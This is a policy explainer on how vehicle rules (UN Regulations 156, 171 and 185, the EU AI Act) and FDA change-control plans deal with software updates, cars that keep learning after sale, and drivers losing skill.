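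Before an update controls a car, its maker can test it in shadow mode, in which the approved version drives while the new one receives the same camera images and records what it would have done. If the two disagree at 40 places in 1,000 km, engineers can examine those 40. They can't see what would have happened if the new version had been driving, because the surrounding traffic reacted to the approved one. The driver also never experiences the new behaviour, so engineers can't tell whether it would confuse anyone. No published study appears to compare the faults caught in shadow mode with those that emerge after release.

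Makers can also save up changes, test them together and release them as one version. Owners wait longer for changes, but the authority has a fixed version to examine. Personalisation could work similarly if the car learned only which of five tested styles suits its owner. If a million cars were split evenly among the styles, each style would collect 275 million miles in about 50 days.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, helps when testing has failed. In October 2021 Tesla withdrew version 10.3 of its FSD Beta software within about a day of releasing it, after drivers reported false collision warnings. Tesla told the American regulator that the recall covered 11,704 cars and that the cause was a communication fault between two on-board chips, which could also make the cars brake for no reason. The quick withdrawal depended on many owners noticing the same fault at once, and there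 may be nobody to report a bad habit that one car learns from one owner.

A log of what the car has learned would help with such cases. Crash investigators would need the learned profile as it stood at the time of the crash, as well as the software version. Regulation No 171 requires makers to identify the approved software by number or version, but two cars with identical software could hold very different profiles.

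### What the UN rules say about updates

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers vehicle software updates in countries that apply it. The manufacturer must have an audited system for managing updates and, as the software company itemis explains, must assess whether each update affects an existing approval. If an update fails partway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state. If a change affects Level 2 driver assistance, UN Regulation No 171 lets the approval authority accept it, order more tests or require a new approval.

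This suits a package that the maker sends to every car, but is poorly suited to a car that changes its own settings overnight. No 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including changes to its configuration parameters. On a literal reading, a speed that the car has learned by itself is not an update, and the maker would need approval only for the learning method. An authority could reasonably object that the car's behaviour has still changed. The main text of No 171 does not mention learning.

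In about 2021 an expert told the UN working party on automated vehicles that regulators still had to address continuous learning in individual vehicles, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. In 2022 the carmakers' representative agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects an approved function, according to UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023) described a practice of developing, testing and freezing software before deploying it. Another expert praised this practice, which does not allow for a car that goes on learning after sale.

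In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a different approach in a document listed on GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would audit how a maker manages its AI, including its data, testing and control of changes, and would not have to approve a model again after each update. This could allow cars that learn, but authorities would rely on the maker's procedures and might never examine the version on the road. The working group on AI plans to submit a reference document in June 2027.

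No 171 does limit one kind of learning. The assistance may not exceed the speed the driver has set or, if the driver hasn't set one, the limit it has recognised, and makers may not let drivers set a standing margin above the limit. A Level 2 car that learned from its owner's use of the accelerator to drive at 60 in a 50 zone would seem to break this rule, even though nobody had set a margin. The Porsche cruise control falls outside No 171 because it doesn't steer.

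Makers must also report to the authority, at least once a year, on serious crashes, the distance driven with the system on, and the share of that distance driven with a set speed above the limit. If the system changed significantly during the year, they must give separate figures for before and after each change. A regulator could ask for separate figures for cars with learning on and cars with learning off.

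### The new rules for automated driving

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules also cover Level 3 systems, for which the forum already had a narrower regulation, No 157, on automated lane-keeping. They were not yet binding in early December. According to the United Nations' formal notice (2026), the new regulation, No 185, will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No 26, is for countries under a separate agreement, including the United States.

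The UN's draft rules on automated driving systems rely less on pass-or-fail tests than older rules do. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), they rely more on the maker's safety management, monitoring after sale and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The vehicle must be at least as safe as one driven by a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

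A safety case suits a changing system better than a fixed list of tests because the maker can revise the argument when the system changes, but it also leaves more to judgement. Japan has raised a related worry about "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Investigators may find it hard to reproduce such a model's decisions or trace the cause of a crash. Amendments could follow, but the working group's final proposals are not due until January 2029.

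### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires makers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the data used later. Under Article 43, a change that the maker specified at the first assessment and documented does not count as a substantial modification and needs no new assessment.

An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

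Most of them will not bind carmakers directly even then, because only a few of the Act's articles apply to type-approved vehicles. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. The provision on changes fixed in advance is not among those requirements, so carmakers cannot simply rely on it.

### Changes agreed in advance for medical software

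The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has put the same idea into practice. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how makers of AI medical software can get changes approved in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and their possible effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The maker can then make those changes without a new application, while changes outside the plan may need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). A plan may allow devices to adapt differently at different hospitals. The guidance creates no legal duties, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens, but a maker must follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

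A plan for a car that learns cornering speeds might look like this:

- the car may change its planned speed in a bend, but never beyond the legal limit or 3 metres per second squared
- it may do so only after the driver has made similar corrections on three separate drives
- the maker tests the learning method on recorded corrections, including accidental ones, before release
- the car returns to the factory speed if the driver brakes in that bend twice

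When colonoscopy software marks a growth, a pathologist can examine the tissue and say whether it was an adenoma, so the maker can score each new version against confirmed answers. This would be hard to do for a driving system, because nobody can say as definitely whether 73 km/h was the right speed for a bend. Its maker would have to rely on indirect signs of a poor choice, such as hard braking or drifting out of the lane, which are rare and sometimes have other causes.

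### Does anyone have to measure the operator's skill?

None of these rules requires a maker to find out how well people perform without the system.

| Rules | What they require about the operator |
|---|---|
| UN No 171 (Level 2) | The car monitors hands and gaze; the maker reports how often drivers stopped responding |
| UN No 185 (Level 3) | The car checks that the driver is ready before handing over |
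| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Organisations using the system assign competent, trained people to oversee it |
| FDA change plans | The plan covers the device's performance, not the clinician's unaided work |

Regulation No 171 comes closest to addressing drivers' loss of skill, but does not cover it. A car must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds, and strengthen the warning within another three. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin to stop itself at most ten seconds later. At 100 km/h, it could travel 500 metres in those 18 seconds. The system can detect that a driver has looked away but, according to the regulation's introduction, cannot directly detect a wandering mind. A camera also cannot detect that a driver is out of practice.

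The introduction also mentions reassessing drivers who use such systems, as part of a wider question about driver education, but the regulation sets no requirements for drivers. It requires makers to allow for reaction time so that a driver can always step in safely. Makers presumably calculate this for a driver of ordinary skill. If drivers lost skill over several years, the safety margin would shrink even though the approved software had not changed.

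A Level 3 system must verify that the driver is ready before it transfers control, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed a stricter definition of readiness. The driver would have to be in a position to reach the controls, be looking at the relevant parts of the road and have responded appropriately to the handover. Someone who has not steered through a fast bend for a year could meet all three conditions. American aviation regulators go further and require airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand.

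Makers could measure skill at little extra cost, because many cars already record speed and lane position when the driver is steering. The yearly report under No 171 could include how steadily drivers hold their lane in the first kilometre after switching the assistance off, grouped by how much they have used it over the past year. Tired drivers and those still out of the loop would distort the result, and people who rely heavily on assistance may have been weaker drivers to begin with. Following the same drivers from the month they bought the car would partly correct for this. The report would need only group averages, so makers would not have to share any individual driver's record.
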